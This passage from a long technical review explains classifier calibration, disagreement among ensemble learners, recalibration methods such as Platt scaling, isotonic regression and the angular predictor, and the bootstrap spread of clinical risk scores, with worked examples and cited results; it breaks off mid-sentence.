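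Spread sets a lower limit on the error rate. The variance of A can't be negative, so m² is at most ρq₁, and the correlation between a learner and the target is at most √(q₁/q₀). When q₁/q₀ is 0.9, the error rate is at least 10 percent. Large disagreement is therefore evidence of error. Spread sets no matching upper limit, since learners that agree completely can have any error rate up to one half.

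Labeled data make it possible to calculate the missing number, m. A single learner's error rate in this model is (1/π) · arccos(m/√(ρq₀)), so a measured error rate of 23 percent and q₀ = 4 give m = 1.5, which determines the whole calibration curve. With labels, though, one could also measure calibration without relying on the model.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

The share of learners that vote for class 1 on an input is itself a kind of confidence score. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) shows that if this share is calibrated, the expected disagreement rate equals the expected error rate. Suppose that 80 percent of the learners vote for class 1 on each of a group of inputs, and 80 percent of those inputs have label 1. A randomly chosen learner then matches the label as often as it matches another randomly chosen learner. The paper adds that in practice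 one pair of learners is enough to estimate the error rate well.

In the normal model we can write the condition down. The two rates are equal when

q₁ = m √(q₀/ρ),

and a short calculation shows that the voting share of a large ensemble is calibrated under exactly the same condition. In the table it holds only for m = 1.8, where the error rate is indeed 14 percent. For the smaller values of m, the disagreement rate understates the error, by 9 points in one case and 23 in the other, because the learners make too many of their mistakes together.

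Even when the condition holds, only the voting share is calibrated, not the logistic score. In the column with m = 1.8, about 99 percent of other learners vote for class 1 on inputs that one learner scores at 0.9, and 99 percent of these inputs have label 1, so the score is 9 points too low. Even if someone used labels to confirm that the disagreement rate matches the error rate, this wouldn't show that a score of 0.9 means 90 percent.

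### Infinitely many features

As N goes to infinity with the ratio of n to d fixed, q₁ approaches q₀ and the disagreement rate falls to zero. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) explain why in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* for regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. A penalised fit depends on the features only through the dot products between the feature vectors of different inputs and of each input with itself. Each dot product is an average over N random features, so it converges to a fixed value as N grows. In the limit, all learners have the same dot products and therefore learn the same function. The same argument applies to the logistic loss.

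The shared error A need not go to zero in this limit. With q₀ = q₁ = 4 and m = 0.8, all learners give the same score to any given input, but only 68 percent of the inputs with a score of 0.9 have label 1. The learners agree exactly, so retraining with new random features would reproduce each wrong score.

The calculations of Loureiro and colleagues suggest that adding features eventually stops reducing A. They split the error rate into the part that remains after averaging infinitely many learners and the part that averaging removes. Past the interpolation threshold, the first part stays constant as N grows. It equals (1/π) · arccos(m/√(ρq₁)), so the ratio of the target part to the shared error also stays constant. Any further improvement from a larger learner comes from a smaller B_k.

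*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for regression without a penalty, under much weaker assumptions about the features. The paper proves that if each learner has more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many learners equals a single learner with infinitely many features. The variance among learners on an input is therefore the expected squared distance between a finite learner's prediction and the infinite learner's. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, not how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

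Dern and colleagues also warn against assuming normally distributed features when studying this variance, as most exact theories do. They find that, for such features, the variance on an input is proportional to the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would assign to it, divided by N − n − 1, which would make the variance a measure of Bayesian uncertainty, apart from its scale. This proportionality fails for more realistic features. With 6 training examples and 200 piecewise linear features, the variance among learners and the Gaussian process uncertainty differed substantially from one input to another.

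This objection doesn't invalidate the formulas for q₀ and q₁. Dern and colleagues accept the normal approximation for high-dimensional limits, and Loureiro and colleagues' simulations support it for averages over all inputs. But the objection does make it risky to treat the spread on a particular input as a sign that this input is especially uncertain.

### What a new training set would add

The shared error A comes from chance variation in the training set that all the learners use. If each learner had its own training set, A would become part of that learner's own error. In this model, where inputs have no preferred direction, the learners would then share only the target part, so q₁ would fall to m²/ρ.

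The three columns of the table would differ if each learner had its own training set. The learners would disagree on 45 percent of inputs for m = 0.8, 31 percent for m = 1.5 and 20 percent for m = 1.8. If q₀ were also known, one could compute the calibration curve from the spread without labels. The columns look alike when all learners train on the same data because the spread then leaves out the part of the error that distinguishes the three cases.

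This works only because the model is so symmetric. If all learners make the same systematic mistake whatever data they get, as in the blood-marker example, fresh data won't reveal it.

Lee and colleagues confirm the contrast between the kinds of spread for regression, measuring spread as the average squared difference between two learners' predictions. Without a penalty, the shared-sample spread goes to zero as the number of features grows, so in that limit the training sample alone determines the learner. The shared-weight and independent spreads don't go to zero.

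In practice, people usually estimate the spread by resampling the data set they have instead of training on new ones. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024) test this method with the same kind of theory in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*. They give every training example a random weight for each learner (0 or 1 for random subsets, a random count for the bootstrap) and compute the size of one fitted weight vector and its overlap with another. The resampling estimate of the variance is the size minus the overlap, just as the variance of B_k is q₀ − q₁. They then compare this estimate with the variance over new data sets.

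With many examples per dimension, the methods estimate the variance accurately. For ridge regression (linear regression with a squared-length penalty) on n examples in d dimensions, the true variance shrinks like d/n and the error of the bootstrap estimate like (d/n)³. With few examples per dimension, the estimates are unreliable, and with fewer examples than dimensions, they are inconsistent even with the best penalty. Logistic regression behaves similarly, and a suitable penalty reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. One reason is that any two bootstrap samples share about 40 percent of the original examples, so the learners trained on them are still affected by many of the same chance features of the data.

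*Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) derives the limiting correlation between two logistic regressions fitted to random subsets of the same data, and shows how to estimate it from the data alone. The aim is to predict how well the average of many such fits will perform and to choose the subset size.

### Averaging the learners

If several learners are available, one can combine them instead of picking one. The average of K pre-activations contains the target part and A unchanged, while the separate errors partly cancel. Its variance is

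q₁ + (q₀ − q₁)/K,

which shrinks towards q₁ as K grows, and its covariance with the target is still m. In the illustration with m = 1.5, the error rate falls from 23.0 percent for one learner to 21.7 percent for three and 21.0 percent for infinitely many. With m = 0.8, where almost all of the error is shared, even infinitely many learners only lower it from 36.9 to 36.1 percent.

Loureiro and colleagues compare this average with a majority vote. They call the first method score averaging, although it averages pre-activations, not their sigmoids. For K = 3 and the same settings as before, averaging gave a lower test error than voting at every N. Voting gives a nearly undecided learner the same weight as a confident one. With pre-activations of 3, −0.2 and −0.3, for example, the majority vote is class 0, but the average is 0.83, which gives class 1.

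Averaging works better than a majority vote because the pre-activations are normally distributed. A majority vote among an odd number of learners gives the same result as taking the sign of the median pre-activation, and the median of normal variables is a noisier estimate of their centre than the mean. For three learners, averaging cuts the variance of the separate errors to 33 percent of its original value, while taking the median cuts it only to 45 percent. As the number of learners K grows, both methods converge to the sign of the part that the learners share, so the difference disappears.

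Averaging also changes calibration, sometimes for the worse. To get the calibration curve for infinitely many learners, we replace q₀ by q₁ in the formula for the frequency. At a score of 0.9, the frequency rises from 0.68 to 0.70 for m = 0.8, which barely reduces the overconfidence. For m = 1.5 it rises from 0.89 to 0.93, so averaging nearly calibrated learners makes the result underconfident. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes the more general point that combining perfectly calibrated classifiers usually doesn't give a calibrated one.

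Averaging the scores instead of the pre-activations pulls the result further towards one half. With q₀ − q₁ = 0.4, an input whose average pre-activation corresponds to a score of 0.9 gets a mean score of about 0.885. This helps if the learners are overconfident and makes underconfidence worse. Either way, the combined score needs its own calibration check, even if each learner has already been checked.

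If one can choose the learners' size, averaging several has little advantage over training one large learner. Ruben and colleagues prove for ridge regression that if one divides a fixed number of features evenly among K learners and tunes the penalty, the error is lowest for K = 1. They also trained random features models to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 photographs, and found that adding training examples or features per learner usually reduced the error more than adding learners did. They infer that most of the error on these images was of the kind that averaging can't remove, which corresponds to A.

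## Correcting the score: recalibration in theory and experiment

The length-and-angle formula gives the frequency of label 1 at every score. In the example for the theory without a penalty, only 72 percent of the inputs with a score of 0.9 had label 1, so a calibrated classifier would report 0.72 for them. But the formula contains the true weights, which are unknown. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur make it a usable correction by estimating the angle θ between the true and the fitted weights.

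### The angular predictor

Li and Sur scale the true weights so that the true pre-activation u has variance 1 across inputs. They include the original scale and any intercept in the link function g, which converts u into a probability. For example, if the true log-odds are 3u + 1, then g(u) = σ(3u + 1).

The correction divides the fitted pre-activation z by |w|, so that it also has variance 1, and shrinks the result by the cosine of the angle. It then averages g over normal noise whose standard deviation is the sine of the angle:

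f(z) = E[ g( cos θ · z/|w| + sin θ · Z ) ].

(If the features are correlated, |w| stands for the standard deviation of z across inputs, and the angle changes accordingly.)

For logistic labels without an intercept, f is the length-and-angle formula written as a function of z. If the fitted weights pointed in exactly the right direction, the noise would be zero and f would equal the true probability. If they were at 90 degrees to that direction, the term with z would be zero and f would equal the base rate for every input.

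f(z) is calibrated when the features are normally distributed. By the reasoning behind the length-and-angle formula, u is then normal with mean cos θ · z/|w| and variance sin²θ among inputs with the same z, so f(z) is exactly their average true probability. The average true probability among all inputs with f(z) = p is therefore p, and a fraction p of them have label 1.

This holds for any weight vector and any n and d, if the angle is exact. With a consistent estimate of the angle, the gap goes to zero as n and d grow in proportion.

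Calibration alone doesn't single out f, because giving everyone the base rate is also calibrated. Li and Sur therefore ask which function of z comes closest to the true probability q. For squared error, any other function F satisfies

E[(q − F)²] = E[(q − f)²] + E[(f − F)²].

The cross term is zero because q − f averages to zero among inputs with the same z. The error is therefore lowest when F equals f. Li and Sur prove the same for every Bregman divergence, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the excess logistic loss. The first term on the right is the grouping loss, which no function of z can remove.

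### Estimating the angle

Because the true weights have length 1 after scaling, cos θ is the inner product w·w\* divided by |w|. Li and Sur estimate the square of this inner product from the training data with a formula by the statistician Pierre Bellec. It uses the pull rᵢ = yᵢ − σ(tᵢ) that each training example exerts on the fit. For independent features of variance 1,

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + v·w = k·w\* + noise.

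Here v is the average rate at which an example's pull weakens as the pre-activation it would have without that pull rises, and it can be computed from the fit. The number k is unknown, but we can eliminate it with two measurements of the left side. The squared length of the left side, minus the expected contribution of the noise, is k². The inner product of the left side with w, corrected for each example's influence on its own pre-activation, is k(w·w\*). Dividing the square of the corrected inner product by the corrected squared length gives (w·w\*)².

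A square doesn't reveal the sign, so Li and Sur estimate it by setting aside some labelled examples and checking whether higher pre-activations go with label 1. The probability of getting the sign wrong falls exponentially with the number of these examples.

The method needs few held-out labels, but Li and Sur assume that g and the covariance of the features are known. The covariance could come from a large unlabelled data set. For labels that follow the sigmoid, knowing g means knowing the intercept and the strength of the signal, which one would have to estimate separately, as Sterzinger does.

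### When Platt scaling finds the same correction

Platt scaling uses only held-out labels, not the angle or the covariance. As the held-out set grows, the loss that Platt scaling minimises approaches the expected loss, and f has the lowest expected loss of any function of z. Platt scaling therefore converges to the angular predictor if some slope and intercept reproduce f.

Li and Sur prove that this happens when the link is a probit curve, g(u) = Φ(αu + β), and Platt scaling uses the same curve. Averaging Φ over normal noise only flattens it:

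E[ Φ(m + vZ) ] = Φ( m / √(1 + v²) ).

So f(z) has the form g(az + c), with slope

a = cos θ / ( |w| √(1 + α² sin²θ) ).

The sigmoid nearly has this property, which is why a single temperature almost removed the gap in the random features model. In the theorem, the training set is fixed and only the held-out set grows.

*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) gives a second case in which Platt's form is exact. If the pre-activation z is normally distributed within each class, with the same variance, the true log-odds are a linear function of z. If the variances differ, with s₀² for label 0 and s₁² for label 1, the log-odds also contain a z² term with coefficient 1/(2s₀²) − 1/(2s₁²). When s₀² = 1 and s₁² = 4, this coefficient is 0.375, and label 1 becomes more likely at both very high and very low values of z, so no increasing function of z can give the correct probability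 everywhere.

Li and Sur simulated a classifier with 1,000 training examples, 2,000 correlated normal features and a squared-length penalty. The labels followed σ(3u + 1). The true inner product w·w\* was 0.4526, and their estimate was 0.4356. In 5,000 repetitions with 100 held-out points, they got the sign wrong 0.89 percent of the time. The angular predictor was close to the diagonal in the reliability diagram, whereas Platt scaling with 100 held-out points failed to calibrate the score. With a large held-out set it succeeded. (The text gives the size of this set as 20,000, and one caption gives 2,000.)

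In terms of the ordinary sigmoid, Platt scaling's fitted slope was 1.02 and its intercept was 0.54. The theorem gives 0.90 and 0.52, with a probit curve in place of the sigmoid. A slope near 1 means the penalty had already brought the weights to about the right length. The ordinary logistic score mainly lacked an intercept, because Li and Sur had fitted the classifier without one.

The angular predictor remained accurate when the simulation was repeated with features that were either −1 or 1, with uniformly distributed features, and with a clipped straight line as the link. The individual features therefore don't have to be exactly normally distributed.

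### Real features with simulated labels

The estimate of the inner product was unstable on real data, so Li and Sur kept the real features but simulated the true weights and the labels. They gave the angular predictor the true angle and compared the predictor with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a nondecreasing step function instead of a sigmoid. Both of these methods had to learn from 100 or 500 held-out labels. The table shows the resulting ECE.

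| Features | Uncorrected | Angular | Platt, 100 | Platt, 500 | Isotonic, 100 | Isotonic, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (ResNet-34 network) | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Newsgroup posts (MiniLM network) | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.111 | 0.081 |
| Molecules (ChemBERTa network) | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Communities and crime (raw features) | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
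| Average of 20 further data sets | 0.143 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.038 |

All the corrections help a great deal. The angular predictor had the lowest ECE on 15 of the 20 further data sets, but it used information that no user would have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the formula still works with real feature distributions, but not that anyone could apply it to real labels, whose link and angle are both unknown.

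Even with the true angle, the formula sometimes fails. On motion-sensor readings from smartphones, the angular predictor had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.033 for isotonic regression with 500 labels. Platt scaling did no better than the angular predictor, at 0.098. The labels followed the assumed model, so the formula probably failed because the true and fitted pre-activations were far from jointly normal.

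### How much of a small ECE is noise

Suppose a bin contains 100 inputs whose score and true probability are both 0.8. The observed frequency will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average, by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences don't cancel across bins. A perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, tested in ten equal bins, would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.01 on 10,000.

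Most of the additional data sets in the table had between 600 and 1,500 test inputs. The improvement from 0.143 is far too large to be noise, but a difference between 0.026 and 0.034 is hard to interpret, especially because Li and Sur don't state how many bins they used. The photographs had 10,000 test inputs, so the difference between 0.020 and 0.056 is more informative.

Binning can also make the measured calibration error too low, because positive and negative gaps inside the same bin cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that for any choice of bins, there is some data distribution on which a large calibration error goes undetected. It concludes that Platt scaling and temperature scaling are less calibrated than reported. More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer inputs in each, which increases the noise. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves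 that, for a squared version of ECE, the bias from noise becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test inputs.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the test data. A recalibration function is fitted on one part and used on the other only to decide whether each score is too high or too low. If a score s seems too high, the input contributes s − y to the estimate, and if it seems too low, y − s. Take inputs with a score of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.8. If the function marks them as too high, the average contribution is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10, which is the gap between score and frequency. If it marks them as too low, the average contribution is −0.10. Mistakes can only lower the expected estimate, so on average the method doesn't overstate the calibration error.

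To test this, they learned calibration curves from the scores of 176 real binary classifiers and drew new labels from those curves, so that the true errors were known. The median true error was only 0.012. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same points overestimated the true error in 69 to 98 percent of the trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the versions that split the data. Simply giving every bin the same number of inputs also worked well, and the resulting ECE was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy.

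### Isotonic regression and guarantees without a model

Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency of label 1 doesn't fall as the score rises. It sorts the held-out inputs by score and starts with each input in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency of label 1 than the next group up, it merges the two. Each input's corrected score is the frequency of label 1 in its final group. For five inputs with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, the second and third merge, and the corrected scores are 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1.

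The method can follow any increasing calibration curve, including ones that no slope and intercept could match. But with few labels it also fits chance patterns. In the example, it gives two inputs a score of 1 because both happened to have label 1. Platt scaling can guard against this by replacing the labels with slightly softened ones, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. With N₁ held-out examples of label 1 and N₀ of label 0, the targets become (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) and 1/(N₀ + 2). For 20 and 80 examples these are 0.955 and 0.012, so the slope stays finite even if the score separates the held-out labels perfectly.

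Isotonic regression can also have guarantees that Platt scaling can't. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that no method that always maps different scores to different scores can be calibrated in the limit for every data distribution. This rules out such a guarantee for Platt and temperature scaling. When almost every input has its own score, the label frequency at one score can't be estimated from the labels at other scores without assuming something about how the frequency varies. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that merge scores. The same paper proves a guarantee for histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with the observed frequency there, and *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) credits later work with asymptotic guarantees for isotonic regression.

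The impossibility result doesn't contradict Li and Sur's theorem about Platt scaling, because the theorem assumes normally distributed features and a probit link, while the impossibility result concerns guarantees made without such assumptions. In practice, Platt scaling is preferable if the calibration curve is close enough to a sigmoid for the method's smaller sampling error to outweigh its rigidity.

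### Which correction works best

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. They judged binary methods mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label. Recalibration can't lower the refinement error, the part of the loss that remains after the best possible remapping of the scores, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. Methods that merge different scores can raise the refinement error, and the Brier score includes that increase.

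The three binary methods that did best on average were close relatives of logistic regression. Platt scaling was applied to the pre-activation z, quadratic scaling adds a z² term, and beta calibration gives log s and log(1 − s) separate coefficients. Binning methods scored well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. Isotonic regression with its steps joined by straight lines did better than the standard version.

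How much recalibration could help depended on the original model. In 832 experiments with classical models on tabular data, including logistic regression, the uncorrected scores beat about half of the competing methods, and the best correction beat only about 60 percent. Many of these classifiers were already well calibrated, so the noise in fitting a correction could easily outweigh the benefit. In the 13 experiments with binary image classifiers, by contrast, the uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20 percent of the other methods.

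Fitting the sigmoid in Platt scaling to the score s instead of the pre-activation z made the classical models' scores worse on average. No slope a and intercept c satisfy σ(as + c) = s for all scores, so this version distorts the scores of even a perfectly calibrated classifier.

Flexible methods also need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured this for a model that makes several kinds of decisions, with a separate correction for each kind. To bring the average ECE below 65 percent of its original value, temperature scaling needed 10 labels per kind of decision, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Temperature scaling hardly improved with more labels, and with 320 its ECE was still 0.078, compared with 0.046 for Platt scaling. This is a single application, and the exact numbers will vary, but the order is what one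 would expect from the number of quantities each method estimates.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *h-calibration* that a correction fitted by minimising the logistic loss or the squared error is prone to overfitting. They propose a different objective with an explicit bound on the calibration error, and their method had the lowest average error of those they compared on standard benchmarks. They are mainly concerned with neural networks and many classes. For a binary classifier and a two-parameter correction, the results in *CalArena* give little reason to abandon the logistic loss.

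### What recalibration leaves unchanged

An increasing map keeps the inputs in the same order. If a clinic has room for the 100 patients with the highest scores, it will admit the same patients before and after Platt scaling, as long as the fitted slope is positive. *CaliPPer* (2026) points out that the AUROC, the probability that a random input with label 1 scores higher than a random input with label 0, also stays the same. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two inputs, but it can create ties.

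Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of binary predictions by confidence, meaning the distance of the score from one half, but the intercept in Platt scaling can change it. For example, if two predictions have scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the second is more confident. Adding 1 to both log-odds changes the scores to 0.92 and 0.23, which makes the first more confident.

None of these methods adds information about an individual input. In Li and Sur's simulation, the constants for Platt scaling imply an angle of about 61 degrees. At that angle, the true log-odds of inputs with the same score have a standard deviation of about 2.6, even after the best possible correction. The corrected score passes the first test perfectly, but it is nearly useless for judging any one input. Among inputs with a corrected score of 0.7, about two thirds have a true probability between 0.27 and 0.99.

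To do better, a correction has to use something besides the score. The method in *CaliPPer*, designed for predicting molecular binding, lets Platt's slope and intercept depend on an input's distance from known examples, so two inputs with the same original score can get different corrected scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that may decline to answer. To choose better which inputs to decline, they need scores that separate easy inputs from hard ones more reliably, and an increasing correction can't improve that separation.

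With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change the ranking by confidence. Such a classifier computes a logit z_j for each class and usually converts them with the softmax function, which divides exp(z_j) by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The confidence is the largest of the resulting scores. If z₁ is the largest logit and T the temperature, it equals

1 / Σⱼ exp( (z_j − z₁)/T ).

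With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. With more classes, confidence depends on several gaps, and the temperature changes how much each one counts. For example, an input with logits 3, 0 and 0 has confidence 0.91 at T = 1, and an input with logits 2, 0 and −6 has confidence 0.88. At T = 2 their confidences are 0.69 and 0.72, so the order reverses even though both predicted classes stay the same.

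Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, demonstrated the effect of rescaling logits with four normally distributed classes and the best possible linear classifier. They multiplied all logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 and let the classifier decline the inputs with the lowest confidence. The error rate among the remaining inputs depended on the multiplier, so rescaling can make a confidence score look better or worse without changing any prediction. As the multiplier grows, the ranking of inputs by confidence approaches their ranking by the gap between the two largest logits. Liang and colleagues recommend using this gap directly to decide which inputs to decline, since rescaling doesn't change how it ranks them.

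## Experiments that retrain the model: spread on real data

Recalibration uses labels and a single trained classifier, so it can't show whether another training run would have given a person the same score. Checking this requires comparing the scores that several trained classifiers give the same person, but it doesn't require that person's label.

### How to measure the spread

1. Choose what will differ between the training runs: the random seed, a resample of the data set, or a fresh sample from the same population. Keep everything else fixed.
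2. Train K learners, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any feature selection or tuning of the penalty.
3. Score the same new inputs with all K learners.
4. For each input, compute the standard deviation of its K scores and their range from lowest to highest.
5. For each input, find the share of pairs of learners that predict different classes. The average of this share over all inputs is the disagreement rate.

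The table works through this for three patients and five learners, with invented scores.

| Patient | Scores from the five learners | Standard deviation | Range | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.88, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 0.55, 0.40, 0.62, 0.45, 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 0.10, 0.30, 0.15, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The disagreement rate is the average of 0, 0.6 and 0, which is 20 percent. B and C have nearly the same spread, but only B's predicted class depends on the learner. If a doctor treated everyone with a score above 0.22, the learners would disagree about C instead of B.

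Adding learners can only widen the full range of scores, so most studies train a hundred or more and report the range of the middle 95 percent.

### Seeds, resamples and fresh samples

Retraining with only the seed changed shows how much a person's score depends on the random numbers used in training. Retraining on fresh samples shows whether a second team, following the same plan with its own data, would have given that person the same score. Patients and doctors would usually want to know the latter, but hardly anyone has many data sets, so researchers resample the one they have to estimate the spread across fresh samples.

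For logistic regression with a squared-length penalty and fixed features, we can prove without running the seed experiment that every run that reaches the minimum loss gives the same scores. The penalised loss is strictly convex, which means that the midpoint between any two different weight vectors has a lower loss than the average of their losses. If two different vectors shared the lowest loss, their midpoint would have a lower one still, which is impossible, so only one vector has the minimum loss.

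Miller and Blume confirmed this in a simulation with five predictors, but also found that the choice of solver matters. They trained 100 learners of each kind and compared their scores on 10,000 simulated patients. The table shows the average width of the middle 95 percent of scores for patients with a true probability between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Classifier | Fresh samples of 500 | Fresh samples of 5,000 | Seed only, 500 examples | Seed only, 5,000 examples |
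|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exact solver | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, stochastic gradient descent | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Neural network with 33,841 weights | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.093 |

Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using small random batches of examples. The batches presumably keep the weights moving around the minimum, so the scores depend on where training stops. With 5,000 examples, this avoidable spread in the scores was larger than the exact solver's spread across new training sets.

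Ten times as much data narrowed the fresh-sample spread by a factor of about 3.2 for both the exact logistic fit and the network. Classical theory predicts almost exactly this factor, √10, for logistic regression.

Miller and Blume describe the networks' spread across seeds as comparable to the spread from new training data. This is fair with 5,000 examples, but with 500 the spread across seeds was less than a third as wide. These differences did not show up in accuracy, as all the classifiers were right on 72 to 74 percent of patients.

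### Bootstrapping clinical models

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends that medical researchers use the bootstrap to check the spread of every new model. It advises drawing at least 200 bootstrap samples, each as large as the original data set, and training a model on each. For each person, the researchers then average the absolute differences between these models' scores and the original model's score.

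Riley and Collins first demonstrated the problem with simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. One predictor determined the log-odds and ten others were irrelevant. They drew 1,000 training sets of 100 people and fitted a logistic regression to each with a lasso penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets some of them to zero. The average score over the population was fairly stable, between 0.42 and 0.58 for 95 percent of the models. But one person with a true probability of about 0.5 received scores from 0.14 to 0.85.

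A standard formula gives a minimum sample size of 385 people in this setting. At that size, the average score and the calibration curves stabilized, but individual scores still varied widely. The formula is designed for the first of this report's three tests, and meeting its minimum doesn't guarantee that a model passes the third.

Riley and Collins then used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments whose public data set covers 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. An unpenalised logistic regression with seven predictors was very stable on the full data. On average, a bootstrap learner's score differed from the original by 0.0027. With a random subset of 300 patients, including 21 deaths, the average difference rose to 0.03. This average is small because most patients in the data set have a low risk, which leaves their scores little room to vary. A patient with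 an original score of 0.5 got bootstrap scores from 0.1 to 0.8.

The usual performance measures may not show this spread at all. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a lasso model with eight predictors to the full data and to a subset of 500 patients. The AUROC was 0.80 with the full data and 0.82 with the subset, so the subset model looked slightly better. But for a patient with a score of 0.2, the bootstrap scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 with the full data and from about 0 to 0.8 with the subset. The AUROC varied little between bootstrap models because it summarises all pairs of patients, so errors on individuals largely cancel.

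A penalty reduces the spread but doesn't remove it. Riley and Collins added 20 columns of random noise to the seven predictors and trained on 752 patients. The lasso lowered the average difference from 0.038 to 0.029, but patients with an original score of 0.3 still had bootstrap scores from about 0.1 to 0.6. The lasso kept different noise columns in different samples and sometimes dropped real predictors.

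A wide range doesn't always matter for the decision. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* reports a bootstrap range of 0.10 to 0.30 for a child with a score of 0.2. The threshold for calling a child high-risk was 0.08, so nearly all the bootstrap learners would have classified this child as high-risk. The score is much less certain than the classification, and a parent who hears "20 percent" learns little more than that the risk is above the threshold.

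### Spread that more data doesn't remove

The bootstrap keeps the modelling plan fixed. Another team might choose a different plan, measure the predictors differently or work in a different hospital. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these differences add to the spread in the predicted risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

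They set aside 100 real patients for testing. They then generated 100,000 synthetic patients per hospital from the remaining records of three hospitals, to have enough data for large training sets. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors. They combined 33 modelling choices, 6 ways of defining the data and 3 hospitals into 594 scenarios, and trained 100 learners for each. The table gives the width of the middle 95 percent of a patient's scores, averaged over the test patients.

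| Training examples | Preferred model, only the sample varies | Everything varies |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

More data nearly eliminated the spread when only the sample varied, but barely reduced it when everything varied. Decisions at a risk threshold of 0.1 showed the same pattern. The share of learners that contradicted the majority fell from 6 to 1 percent when only the sample varied, and from 12 to 11 percent when everything did.

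No single choice explains the remaining spread. With 10,000 examples, the average width was 0.11 when only the details of the logistic regression changed, 0.09 when only the data definitions changed, and 0.11 when only the hospital changed.

The figure of 0.39 could be too high or too low. The share of synthetic patients with malignant tumours ranged from 23 to 50 percent across hospitals, so a learner from one hospital may correctly give higher scores than a learner from another. The scenarios also include practices that statisticians advise against, such as reducing a continuous measurement to "above or below the median". But Barreñada and colleagues never varied the six predictors, and they think their estimate is too low.

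They also ran into the overlap problem that the theory of resampling predicts. When they drew training samples of 400 from only about 1,000 real patients per hospital, the results differed from those with the large synthetic sets. They suspected that the training samples were too similar to show much of the spread. Synthetic data sets as small as the real ones reproduced the results from the real patients, which supports this explanation.

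Even two versions of logistic regression can lead to different decisions. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Unpenalised logistic regression and logistic regression with a squared-length penalty both had an AUROC of 0.84. Doctors in this setting use a threshold of 0.02, because missing a clot can be fatal. The unpenalised model put 31 percent of the patients without a clot below the threshold, while the penalised model put nobody below it. One patient scored 0.011 with the unpenalised model and 0.028 with the penalised one.

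Theory explains the direction of this difference. A penalty pulls scores toward the base rate, which was 19 percent here, so it raises the lowest scores. This hardly changes how patients rank, but it can leave no scores below a very low threshold.

### Scores from nearly equally good classifiers

Retraining finds different classifiers only by chance. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) instead search for the classifiers that change a particular person's score the most while fitting the data almost as well.

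Suppose a logistic regression gives someone a score of 0.1. Watson-Daniels and colleagues refit the model with this person's score constrained to be at least 0.4, and check how much the average training loss rises. If it rises by no more than a chosen tolerance ε, 0.4 is a viable score for this person. Repeating this for other target scores gives the person's viable range. In a small example with two features, two classifiers had losses of 0.41 and 0.42 and made the same yes-or-no predictions, but gave one person scores of 0.093 and 0.400.

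On real data they computed two summaries. Ambiguity is the share of people whose score some near-optimal classifier changes by at least 0.2. Discrepancy is the largest share whose scores a *single* near-optimal classifier changes by that much. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the results were:

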